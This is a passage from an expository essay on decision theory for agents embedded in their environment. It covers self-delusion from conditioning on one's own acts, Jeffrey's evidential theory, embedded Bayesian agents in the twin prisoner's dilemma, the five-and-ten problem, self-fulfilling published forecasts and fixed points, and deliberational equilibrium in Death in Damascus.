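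Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the experts were right 90% of the time. For someone watching an expert choose the left box, Bayes' theorem gives

c(prize on left | expert chose left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This is correct, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is.

Now the agent has to choose for itself. Its model gives each box a 0.5 probability of holding the prize, so it picks one at random and happens to choose the left. If it conditions on this pick as it would on an expert's, its credence that the prize is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it had picked the right-hand box, it would have become 90% confident in that one instead. Either way, it finds the prize only half the time.

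If the agent keeps picking without opening a box, its delusion grows, and it eventually becomes certain where the prize is. After one pick of the left box, the model's probability that the next pick will be left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent follows its model, so it picks left with that probability, and a second left pick raises its credence that the prize is in the left box to about 0.99. This has the same structure as repeated Leap, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

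Feedback from the world doesn't always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent that had learned from an expert playing five slot machines. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine paid out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. If the agent conditions on its own choice of a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, against any one of the others, rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of only 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so choosing a machine and losing doubles the odds that it is the best.

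Machine 1 was the best in every run. In one of three runs, the agent that conditioned on its choices played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In another, it played mostly machine 2. Three runs are too few to show how often the agent mostly plays a worse machine, but the factors of 6 and 3 explain why it does.

The remedy is to treat one's own act as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. An agent that conditions on everything, including its own pick, computes

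c(location | pick, result) ∝ c(location) × P(pick | location) × P(result | location, pick)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". An agent that intervenes leaves out the middle factor:

c(location | do(pick), result) ∝ c(location) × P(result | location, pick)

The middle factor describes how experts choose, which is irrelevant to a blind pick. Without that factor, the agent's credence that the prize is on the left stays at 0.5 until the agent opens a box. In the slot-machine simulation, the agent that intervened ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three of its runs.

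An agent that is separate from its environment, as AIXI is, already updates in this second way, because only percepts change the weights of its hypotheses. Ortega and colleagues observe that control theory also treats the controller as external to the probabilistic model, and an action only selects which distribution applies. They also mention a possible parallel in the brain. When the motor system sends a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the effects of the person's own movement. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

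Replacing the states isn't enough, because the agent must also avoid using its act as evidence about which state it is in. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that once agents condition on their own acts, their credences in counterfactuals collapse into ordinary evidential probabilities. For instance, the blind agent should have a credence of 0.5 in "if I were to pick left, I would find the prize", but conditioning on having picked left raises this to 0.9.

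To apply the remedy, an agent needs to know what causes what, and it can't always tell this from the statistics alone. Suppose someone waits for the agent to pick a box and then puts the prize in that box 90% of the time. The pick and the prize would match 90% of the time, as before, but the agent would now be right to have a credence of 0.9 after picking. The remedy makes no difference if the agent sees everything that guided the experts. An agent that already knows where the prize is learns nothing about it from its own pick, whether it conditions or intervenes.

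The self-delusion argument doesn't show that an agent should never treat its acts as evidence. The blind agent's mistake was to apply a model of experts to a pick that no expert made. If its model had included who was choosing, it could have conditioned on "I picked left without knowing anything" and kept its credence at 0.5. Some acts are evidence. If the man on the rooftop finds that he has fired, he learns that he is probably the vigilante, and so that there is probably extra security. He would ignore this if he treated the shot purely as an intervention. Some philosophers respond by denying that a deliberating agent should have credences about its own acts, while others build joint models that predict the agent's actions along with its percepts.

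### Influence outside the output channel

The repair of Promotion worked because the boss heard only Alice's announcement. In the original case, he reads her credence from her face. If she announces 0.1 but her actual credence is 0.9, he will see the 0.9, and her chance of promotion will be 0.1.

The damage depends on how much the boss relies on her face. Suppose he gives equal weight to her announcement and her private credence, and compares the average with his threshold. If she announces 0.1 and her credence is c, her chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5c = 0.95 − 0.5c. With a credence of 0.9, her chance is 0.5. If her face counted for 1% of the average instead, the same credence would give her a chance of 0.892, so it would be nearly right.

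Defenders of the separation can reply that an agent's private beliefs rarely affect its environment except through its actions, or that the effect is usually small enough to ignore. This is reasonable for many published forecasts, because newspaper readers see the printed number and have little access to what the staff privately believe. It is less convincing for a climber whose doubt makes her hands shake, or for an agent whose copy can run the same calculation.

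The other reply treats the leak as an extra output. Hutter says that large enough input and output spaces "serve every need", so Alice's expression could count as part of her action. Each state would then specify what follows every combination of announcement and expression. With the boss who weighs both equally, Alice does best to announce 0 and look certain of failure, which guarantees the promotion. But if she planned to do this, she would expect the promotion, and her expression would show that.

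Alice therefore has to rule out combinations that she can't produce. If she announces 0 with credence c, her chance is 1 − 0.5c, which equals her credence only when both are 2/3. Announcing 0 with that credence is her best available option. The extra channel describes the boss correctly, but Alice still needs the fixed-point equation to find her options, and Savage's rule doesn't supply it.

Adopting a credence could also count as an act itself. Konek and Levinstein evaluate such acts, although they acknowledge that people don't directly control which credences they have. If Alice could make herself certain of failure, she would be guaranteed the promotion, and her belief would be false.

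Calling the leak an output helps AIXI even less, because its predictions are uncomputable. No program it considers could compute them in full and respond to them as the boss responds to Alice's face.

Separating the agent from the environment also fails when the environment changes how the agent works. AIXI plans as though it will choose its best option at every future move. Suppose a drug gives such an agent a reward of 1 today but makes it choose badly tomorrow, when one lever will give a reward of 10 and another will give nothing. The agent values taking the drug at 1 + 10 = 11 and refusing it at 10. It takes the drug, pulls the wrong lever and ends up with 1. It already expected the wrong lever to give nothing, so seeing this happen gives it no reason to refuse the drug next time.

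Hutter discusses a simpler kind of damage, a malfunction that lowers a robot's reward and so gives it a reason to maintain itself. He concedes that a robot whose battery suddenly runs out may have had no time to learn this, and concludes that such robots need some built-in abilities to survive. The extra-channel reply can handle a dead battery, because the agent can treat it as an environment in which no action earns reward any more.

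A defender might treat the drug in the same way, as something that jams the good lever. The agent could learn this if it had a record of choosing the good lever and receiving nothing. But the drugged agent chose the bad lever, so that is what it recorded. It would have to work out later what it would have chosen without the drug and record that instead, which is not part of AIXI's design.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed removing the boundary between agent and environment altogether. In their proposal, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, so the environment can read or rewrite any part of it. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

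## The case for agents that predict their own actions

An agent can include itself in its model of the world and still distinguish its actions from its percepts, while predicting both. On this view, the agent's next action is a fact about the world like any other, so the agent should have a credence in it and learn from it. The self-delusion argument is an objection to this kind of learning.

### Acts as propositions

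Richard Jeffrey laid the groundwork in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Savage's theory separates states, consequences and acts, and assigns probabilities only to sets of states. Jeffrey's theory treats all three as propositions, such as "It will rain", "I will eat well" and "I will turn the oven on", and each has a probability and a desirability. The probability of the last one is an act credence, the agent's credence that it will perform an act it is now deciding about. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that an option can start as a consequence of one choice, become an act, and end up as part of the state of the world. The agent only has to update the option's probability at each stage.

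The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

des(A or B) = [c(A) × des(A) + c(B) × des(B)] / [c(A) + c(B)]

For the hungry person, turning the oven on was worth 8.5 and leaving it off was worth 0.5. If her credence that she will turn it on is 0.6, her prospects before she decides are worth 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.3. Learning that she will turn it on would be good news, because it would raise this figure to 8.5. Jeffrey's original rule, known as evidential decision theory, is to perform the act that would be the best news. Her credence of 0.6 doesn't affect the comparison, because the desirability of each act is calculated on the supposition that she performs it. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* notes that the theory uses no causal notions.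 It represents the oven's effect on dinner only through the conditional probability of a good meal given each act.

Jeffrey's theory also avoids the incoherent acts that are a problem for Savage's. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a theory for agents inside the world should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself, and should leave out events the agent thinks impossible, which Savage's theory does not do.

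The drawback is that preferences no longer determine credences. The hungry person values turning the oven on at +3.2 and leaving it off at −4.8, relative to her present prospects of 5.3. Her preferences fit those values with a credence of 0.6 that she will turn it on, but they fit values of +2.4 and −9.2 with a credence of about 0.79 equally well. An observer who knew all her preferences therefore couldn't work out how confident she was that she would cook. Further assumptions can fix this, for instance by letting her compare probabilities directly.

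### Hypotheses about whole universes

Jeffrey's theory evaluates acts using credences the agent already has. Meulemans and colleagues combine this way of evaluating acts with a theory of learning. Their embedded Bayesian agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. A universe may also contain other agents that try to predict this one.

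Let w(λ | h) be the weight of universe λ after history h. The agent first predicts its own action a:

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

Once it has acted, it updates the weight of each universe:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

It then uses the new weights to predict the percept e:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

When e arrives, the agent updates the weights again in the same way. A decoupled agent such as AIXI skips the first update, which adds weight to universes that gave the act a higher probability than the agent did overall. Suppose an embedded agent gave an act a probability of 0.6 overall. Performing the act multiplies the weight of a universe that gave it 0.9 by 1.5, and halves the weight of a universe that gave it 0.3.

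For each action it could take, the agent works out how much weight it would then give each possible universe, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward under those weights. Its self-prediction ρ(a | h) has no role in this choice, although the prediction comes to match the agent's actual behaviour if its prior gives some weight to the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues say that such an agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in.

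Evidential and causal reasoners also differ on the first update, which a causal reasoner skips when comparing acts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of someone looking at cat pictures, which may be both a way to procrastinate and a sign of bad air in the room.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, despite this difference, the embedded agent chooses as a decoupled agent would if its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else. But these beliefs may be linked, for example because another agent comes from the same designer or has found the same solution to a similar problem.

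Including the agent in its hypotheses also changes what it means to have a good prior. A decoupled agent's environment is the same whatever prior it starts with, but an embedded agent's true universe includes its own choices. Those choices depend on its prior, so changing the prior could change which universe is the true one.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against a copy of itself. Each twin cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

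Suppose the copying is imperfect, so the twin has a 0.9 chance of making the same move. The agent can represent this with four universes, each of which fixes both moves.

| Universe | Agent's payoff | Weight before acting | Weight after cooperating | Weight after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the twin cooperates | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
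| Both defect | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent's credence that it will cooperate is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Cooperating rules out the last two universes and doubles the weights of the first two, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The embedded agent cooperates, although neither twin's move causes the other's in any of the four universes.

A causal reasoner keeps the weights it had before acting, which give the twin a 0.5 chance of cooperating, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3. Defecting is worth more for any fixed credence q that the twin will cooperate, because cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

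The embedded agent's choice depends on how similar the twins are. With these payoffs, it cooperates only if the chance that both twins choose the same action is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, for which the threshold is 0.75.

Cooperation alone doesn't show that an agent has a model of itself. Meulemans and colleagues also describe a decoupled agent that gives weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. This agent can also learn to cooperate, but it does so because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes its twin's. Nothing it observes contradicts this belief. In their view, the embedded agent's advantage is that its prior is better justified. Two identical agents are simpler to describe than two different ones, whereas an environment that happens to copy the agent's moves is an ad hoc hypothesis.

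### Correlation and control

Causal decision theorists object that the embedded agent mistakes correlation for control. Everitt and colleagues discuss a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Suppose the agent is handed a kitten that it would enjoy petting. Half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people would pet the kitten. The agent's credence that it is infected is therefore 0.8 if it pets the kitten and 0.2 if it doesn't. If petting is worth 1 and infection is worth −10, petting has an expected value of 1 − 8 = −7 and refusing has an expected value of −2, so evidential decision theory tells the agent to refuse. But refusing doesn't change whether the agent is infected, and petting the kitten is better by 1 either way.

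A popular argument for cooperating with a twin is that cooperators do better. If twins match 90% of the time, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 1.4. People who refuse to pet the kitten also do better on average than people who pet it, because fewer of them have the parasite. Anyone who accepts the argument for the twins has to accept it for the kitten or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

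The philosopher Ellery Eells tried to defend evidential decision theory by looking at how people deliberate. The parasite presumably works by giving its host an urge to pet cats, so an agent that notices this urge already has the evidence of infection. If infected and uninfected people with the same urge are equally likely to pet the kitten, then petting it provides no further evidence of infection, and the agent can pet it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that this defence fails because deliberation may not lead to the right act, even if it removes every non-causal link between acts and states. Eells's conclusion follows when the right act is better in every state, but in some problems of this kind no act is.

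Eells's defence also poses a problem for Meulemans and colleagues. If the defence succeeds, evidential and causal decision theory agree after deliberation, so applying it to the twins would make the embedded agent defect.

A narrower reply is that the two correlations have different sources. The twins match because they perform the same calculation, so the agent doesn't have the evidence about its twin until it has finished calculating. The figures linking the kitten to the parasite describe people who act on an urge. An agent that knows its decision comes from a calculation the parasite can't influence should not apply those figures to itself, just as the blind agent should not apply a model of experts to its own pick. This reply works for an agent with an accurate model of how it chooses, but not for one that has only learned from the behaviour of others.

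Meulemans and colleagues also argue that causal reasoning is unsuitable for an embedded agent. A causal reasoner treats its act as an intervention from outside the system, which is correct for an agent that really is outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so treating its act as an intervention discards information. They prove that if universes occur with the frequencies in the agent's prior, linked beliefs predict at least as well on average as beliefs that keep the agent and environment separate. This is a good reason to learn from one's acts, provided the prior is reasonable, but a weaker reason to choose by the same rule. A causal reasoner can agree that cooperating would be evidence of a cooperative twin and still defect, because the twin's move doesn't depend on its own.

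Jeffrey came to doubt his original rule. Skyrms attributes this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Jeffrey responded by asking whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. Suppose the twin has decided to cooperate. Its credence that the other will cooperate is then 0.9. With that credence held fixed, switching to defection would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, compared with 2.7 for cooperating. If the twin has instead decided to defect, defecting is worth 1.4 and switching to cooperation is worth 0.3, so only defection is ratifiable.

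### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, taking those as fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played once. Meulemans and colleagues propose alternatives to the Nash equilibrium that allow one player's act to be evidence about the others' acts.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy must be the best one according to its own beliefs, using the embedded rule, and those beliefs must give the correct probabilities for what actually happens. They can be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. If both twins believe that they will make the same move, they both cooperate. If each believes that the other will defect whatever it does itself, they both defect. In both cases, the outcome doesn't contradict their beliefs.

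Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies a similar idea to identical copies of an agent. He calls certain beliefs about how the copies' decisions relate "self-confirming linkings", because they are true if the copies believe them. As in Leap, more than one belief can be self-confirming, so this property doesn't determine which belief an agent should adopt.

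In a full embedded equilibrium, all the agents must also share one account of how their policies depend on each other, and each must use it to judge what departing from its own policy would indicate about the other agents. This account might reflect a known fact, for example that the agents are copies or close relatives. Every full embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no full equilibrium can.

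The main convergence result covers games that the agents repeat forever, seeing every move and knowing their own payoffs. It requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's prior gives positive probability to the process that actually produces its observations. This condition is demanding because the process here includes the agent's own learning. The result also requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that each agent gives every possible history a positive probability. For any margin of error, the agents then almost certainly reach a point after which their policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium to within that margin. If they also share the same prior over universes, their behaviour approaches that of a full embedded equilibrium.

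In one of the paper's examples, two copies of an agent can learn to cooperate, even though they don't know they are copies and each cares only about the current round. Suppose each starts with a credence of 0.2 that they are identical and 0.8 that the other's policy is an independent draw from a prior over policies. With the paper's payoffs, they cooperate once their credence in being identical passes 0.5.

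Both agents defect in the first round. Identical agents would always match, so this raises their credence in the copy hypothesis. If a policy from the prior has a 0.5 chance of defecting in that round, the new credence is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.33. If the chance of defecting in both of the first two rounds is 0.3, and in all of the first three is 0.2, the credence rises to 0.45 and then 0.56, so the agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if the prior gave more than a quarter of its weight to policies that always defect against a defector, their credence would never reach 0.5, and they would defect forever. The convergence theorem allows either outcome, but Meulemans and colleagues favour a prior that leads to cooperation, arguing that describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

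### Acts the agent is sure it will not take

As the agent learns its own policy, its credence that it will do anything else may fall towards zero. This is a problem for a decision rule that relies on conditional probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, its probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined, so it can't use that probability to discover that the $10 is better.

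The usual reply is to make sure the agent is never completely certain. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, and the grain of uncertainty serves the same purpose for Meulemans and colleagues. This is easy to ensure by including a universe in which everything happens at random among those the agent considers possible.

The conditional probability then exists, but it may be arbitrary. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the $5. It assigns nine-tenths of the remaining 0.1% to universes where it takes the $10 and the bill is a worthless fake. Taking the $10 then has an expected value of 0.1 × $10 = $1, so the agent takes the $5. This confirms its prediction but gives it no evidence about the $10 bill.

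The twins face the same difficulty when they become certain that both will cooperate. To give defection a value, Meulemans and colleagues start with a model in which it has a small probability, and let that probability shrink to zero. If the model assigns the small probability to both twins defecting, defection is worth 1 in the limit, and the agent should cooperate. If the model assigns it to the agent defecting while its twin cooperates, defection is worth 5, and the agent should defect. In the limit, both models make the same predictions about what will actually happen, so the agent can't tell from its observations which one to use.

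Demski and Garrabrant also describe a version that uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent is a program with access to its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, P is true" can also prove P. So, given enough time, the agent finds a proof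 of P and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* instead leaves impossible acts out of the agent's preferences. In the discussion below the essay, one of its defenders suggests that "I should have chosen the other room" is often really a lesson for similar choices in future. This makes sense of regret, but it doesn't help an agent that wrongly rules out the $10 before comparing the bills.

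The problem becomes more serious when agents are also uncertain about their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. Decoupled agents can get stuck this way too, but an embedded agent can also get stuck because it treats the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, even if it doesn't think the departure would cause any harm.

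Deliberate exploration can get an agent out of such a trap. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This works for some decoupled agents, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting it to embedded ones. They also warn that random exploration can be dangerous, because an agent that tries everything may do something that leaves it unable to act.

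## The case for predictions that stay correct once they take effect

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses the worse option because its prediction confirms itself. But a forecaster whose predictions have effects also needs a prediction that those effects won't make false. On the equilibrium view, a rational prediction stays correct once the agent has made it, so an agent that knows its response function should look for a fixed point. Economists developed this view for published forecasts, and philosophers later applied it to an agent's predictions about its own choices.

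### Whether a published forecast can be correct

Suppose a pollster finds that 57% of voters would choose candidate A if she published no forecast. Some voters switch to whichever candidate is behind in the forecast, so A loses 0.4 percentage points for every point the forecast puts A above 50%. If the pollster publishes 57%, A gets 57 − 0.4 × 7 = 54.2%. If she publishes 54.2% instead, A gets about 55.3%. Each corrected forecast changes the vote again, so it is wrong too.

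In 1954, two papers argued that this regress doesn't rule out a correct forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the market for a commodity whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast, and Herbert Simon considered elections. Instead of correcting her forecast again and again, the pollster can solve for the number that makes itself true:

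x = 57 − 0.4(x − 50)

The answer is 55%. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call a shift towards the trailing candidate the underdog effect and a shift towards the leader the bandwagon effect (*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*). With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the minus sign becomes a plus and the correct forecast is about 61.7%. The pollster should not publish 57% in either case, although that is the correct private forecast.

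Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct forecast exists whenever the response is continuous and bounded. For a single probability, a drawing is enough to prove this. The drawing is a square with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

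The response function can be drawn as a curve across the square. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the resulting probability can't be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the probability can't be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that meeting point is a fixed point, where f(x) = x. Theorem of the Day's *Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem* illustrates the same fact with two cloth tape measures. However someone twists and folds one along the other, at least one of its marks lines up with the same mark on the other. Brouwer's full theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

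The theorem holds even if repeated corrections don't converge. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it required convergence, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. If the underdog effect is stronger, so that A loses 2 points for every point the forecast is above 50% and gains 2 for every point it is below, a forecast of 57% gives A 43%. Publishing 43% gives A 71%, and publishing 71% gives A 15%. Each correction is further off than the last, but a forecast of about 52.3% would still be correct.

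### When corrections converge

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast of 0 gives a probability of 0.081, and a forecast of 1 gives 0.946. The curve therefore starts above the diagonal and ends below it, as the proof requires, and crosses it at three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows what happens if the newspaper repeatedly replaces its forecast with the resulting probability.

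| Corrections made | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.317 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |

The slope of the curve explains the drift, because each correction near a fixed point multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope there. The slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small errors near those points shrink. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so an error of 0.01 grows to about 0.012 after one correction and keeps growing.

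The response function has only one fixed point if the size of its slope is always below 1 by some fixed margin. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, their outcomes would also be d apart, because each outcome equals its forecast. But forecasts that are d apart can produce outcomes at most L × d apart, where L is the largest size of the slope. This is less than d unless d is zero, so the two fixed points must be the same. This is a simple case of Banach's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that corrections converge from any starting point. In the election with the weaker underdog effect, the slope is −0.4, and successive forecasts miss the fixed point by 2, 0.8 and 0.32 points.

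For a single probability, a weaker condition rules out a second fixed point. If the slope is always below +1, f(x) − x decreases as x increases, so it can equal zero only once. The election with the strong underdog effect has a slope of −2, so it has only one correct forecast, although corrections never reach it.

### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that their forecaster needs to know much more than a private one, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the pollster publishes 55%, but only half as many voters react as she assumed. Then A loses 0.2 points instead of 0.4 for each point the forecast is above 50%, and gets 56%. The correct forecast would have been about 55.8%.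 A correct forecast exists for every level of belief, but the pollster can't calculate it without knowing the actual level.

Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each mistake. Some people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Others are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge of the economy.

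Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Death in Damascus

A person deciding what to do can be in the same position as the pollster, because predicting her own act may give her a reason to change it. In Gibbard and Harper's example, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and promises to come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

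In the version that Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book. Its entries come from reliable predictions made weeks in advance, and he will die exactly if the book names the city he is in. Suppose the book is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is x, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. He can't change the book, so under causal decision theory his options are worth

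U(Aleppo) = 1 − (0.1 + 0.8x) = 0.9 − 0.8x

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8x

If he is sure that he will go to Aleppo, going there is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0.9. If he is sure that he will stay, the values swap. Neither act is ratifiable, because each looks worse than the other once he has decided on it. The two acts are equally good only when x is 1/2. Evidential decision theory avoids this instability because it assigns each act a value of 0.1 whatever x is, but it also gives him no reason to prefer either city.

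Skyrms models this kind of deliberation in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent repeatedly compares the value of each act with the status quo, which is the average value of its acts weighted by its current credence that it will perform each one, and then adjusts those credences. A rule for adjusting them "seeks the good" if it raises the credence in an act only when the act is worth more than the status quo, and raises the total credence in all such acts. According to Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, it would be incoherent for the agent to simply perform whichever act looks best at the start if it thinks that further deliberation might change its decision.

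*Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator, uses the rule

new credence in act A = (k × old credence + gain of A) / (k + sum of all gains)

where an act's gain is the amount by which its value exceeds the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. A larger k makes the agent change its mind more slowly. Suppose the man starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will go to Aleppo. Going is then worth 0.74 and staying 0.26, the status quo is worth 0.356, and Aleppo's gain is 0.384. With k = 1, his credence rises to 0.584 / 1.384, or about 0.42, then to 0.46 and 0.48, and it approaches 1/2. With k = 0.1, he overreacts. His credence jumps to 0.83, falls to 0.15, rises to 0.85 and goes on swinging.

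A credence of 1/2 is a deliberational equilibrium, a state that further deliberation doesn't change. *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) reports Skyrms's proof that such an equilibrium exists whenever the feedback from the agent's credences is continuous. As with the pollster, an equilibrium can exist without the agent reaching it. Armendt notes that the man must reach equilibrium if he adjusts his credences continuously. If he adjusts them in steps, he may oscillate, though he will still settle if the adjustments become small enough over time.

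The equilibrium can differ from 1/2. If avoiding the journey makes staying in Damascus worth an extra 0.1, the two acts are equally good when 0.9 − 0.8x = 0.2 + 0.8x, which gives x = 0.4375. The man should then be slightly more confident that he will stay than that he will leave.

### Whether a decision has to wait for equilibrium

Skyrms holds that deliberation tends to end in equilibrium. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends a deliberational decision theory on which an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium. He starts from the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. The man violates this maxim if he firmly decides on Aleppo, because he can already tell that he will wish he had stayed. Arntzenius treats step-by-step deliberation only as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. Greaves examines a version of the theory for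 beliefs, with credences in place of acts.

Armendt thinks the requirement is unnecessary. In his view, causal decision theory correctly evaluates the man's options at every moment, using the beliefs he has at that moment. Deliberation takes time, and the man may have to leave before he reaches equilibrium. If he reaches it, the acts are tied and he can pick either. The philosopher James Joyce takes a position between the two. He holds that an agent must use all the free information from its deliberation before choosing, which would take the man to equilibrium if thinking longer had no downside for him.

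Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case challenges the claim that the acts are tied. Mary is considering shooting her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but a certain brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Suppose her credence that she would hit him is 0.9 − 0.8x, where x is her credence that she will shoot. Shooting is then worth 6.4 if x is 0.1, and −8 if she is sure she will shoot. At the equilibrium, x is 1/2 and both acts are worth 0, so she may do either. Egan finds it obvious that she should not shoot.

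Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. Mary realises that wanting to shoot is a sign of the lesion, so shooting looks bad. But if she then expects to refrain, she has reason to think she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks good again. This explains how the intuition could arise, but the tie still depends on Mary being undecided, because by the time she is sure she is about to shoot, she will expect to miss.

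A similar gap appears in the Damascus case. At equilibrium, the man values each act at 0.5, although the book is right 90% of the time and so he has only a 0.1 chance of surviving. A causal decision theorist can defend 0.5 as a comparison of what each act would bring about, given what the man believes while undecided, but it is not a forecast of whether he will survive.

Arntzenius describes acting from a credence of 1/2 as performing a mixed act, as if the man had tossed a coin to choose between the cities. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many of these cases the mixed-act solution depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's approach. The man may also be penalised for randomising. In a variant by Paul Weirich, Death finds out if he tosses a coin and comes for him wherever he is. Schwarz points out that Skyrms's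 model may need no coin, because it can be read as specifying only which credences the man should have at the end of deliberation. But on that reading, the model doesn't explain how he finally chooses a city.

### Responses that jump

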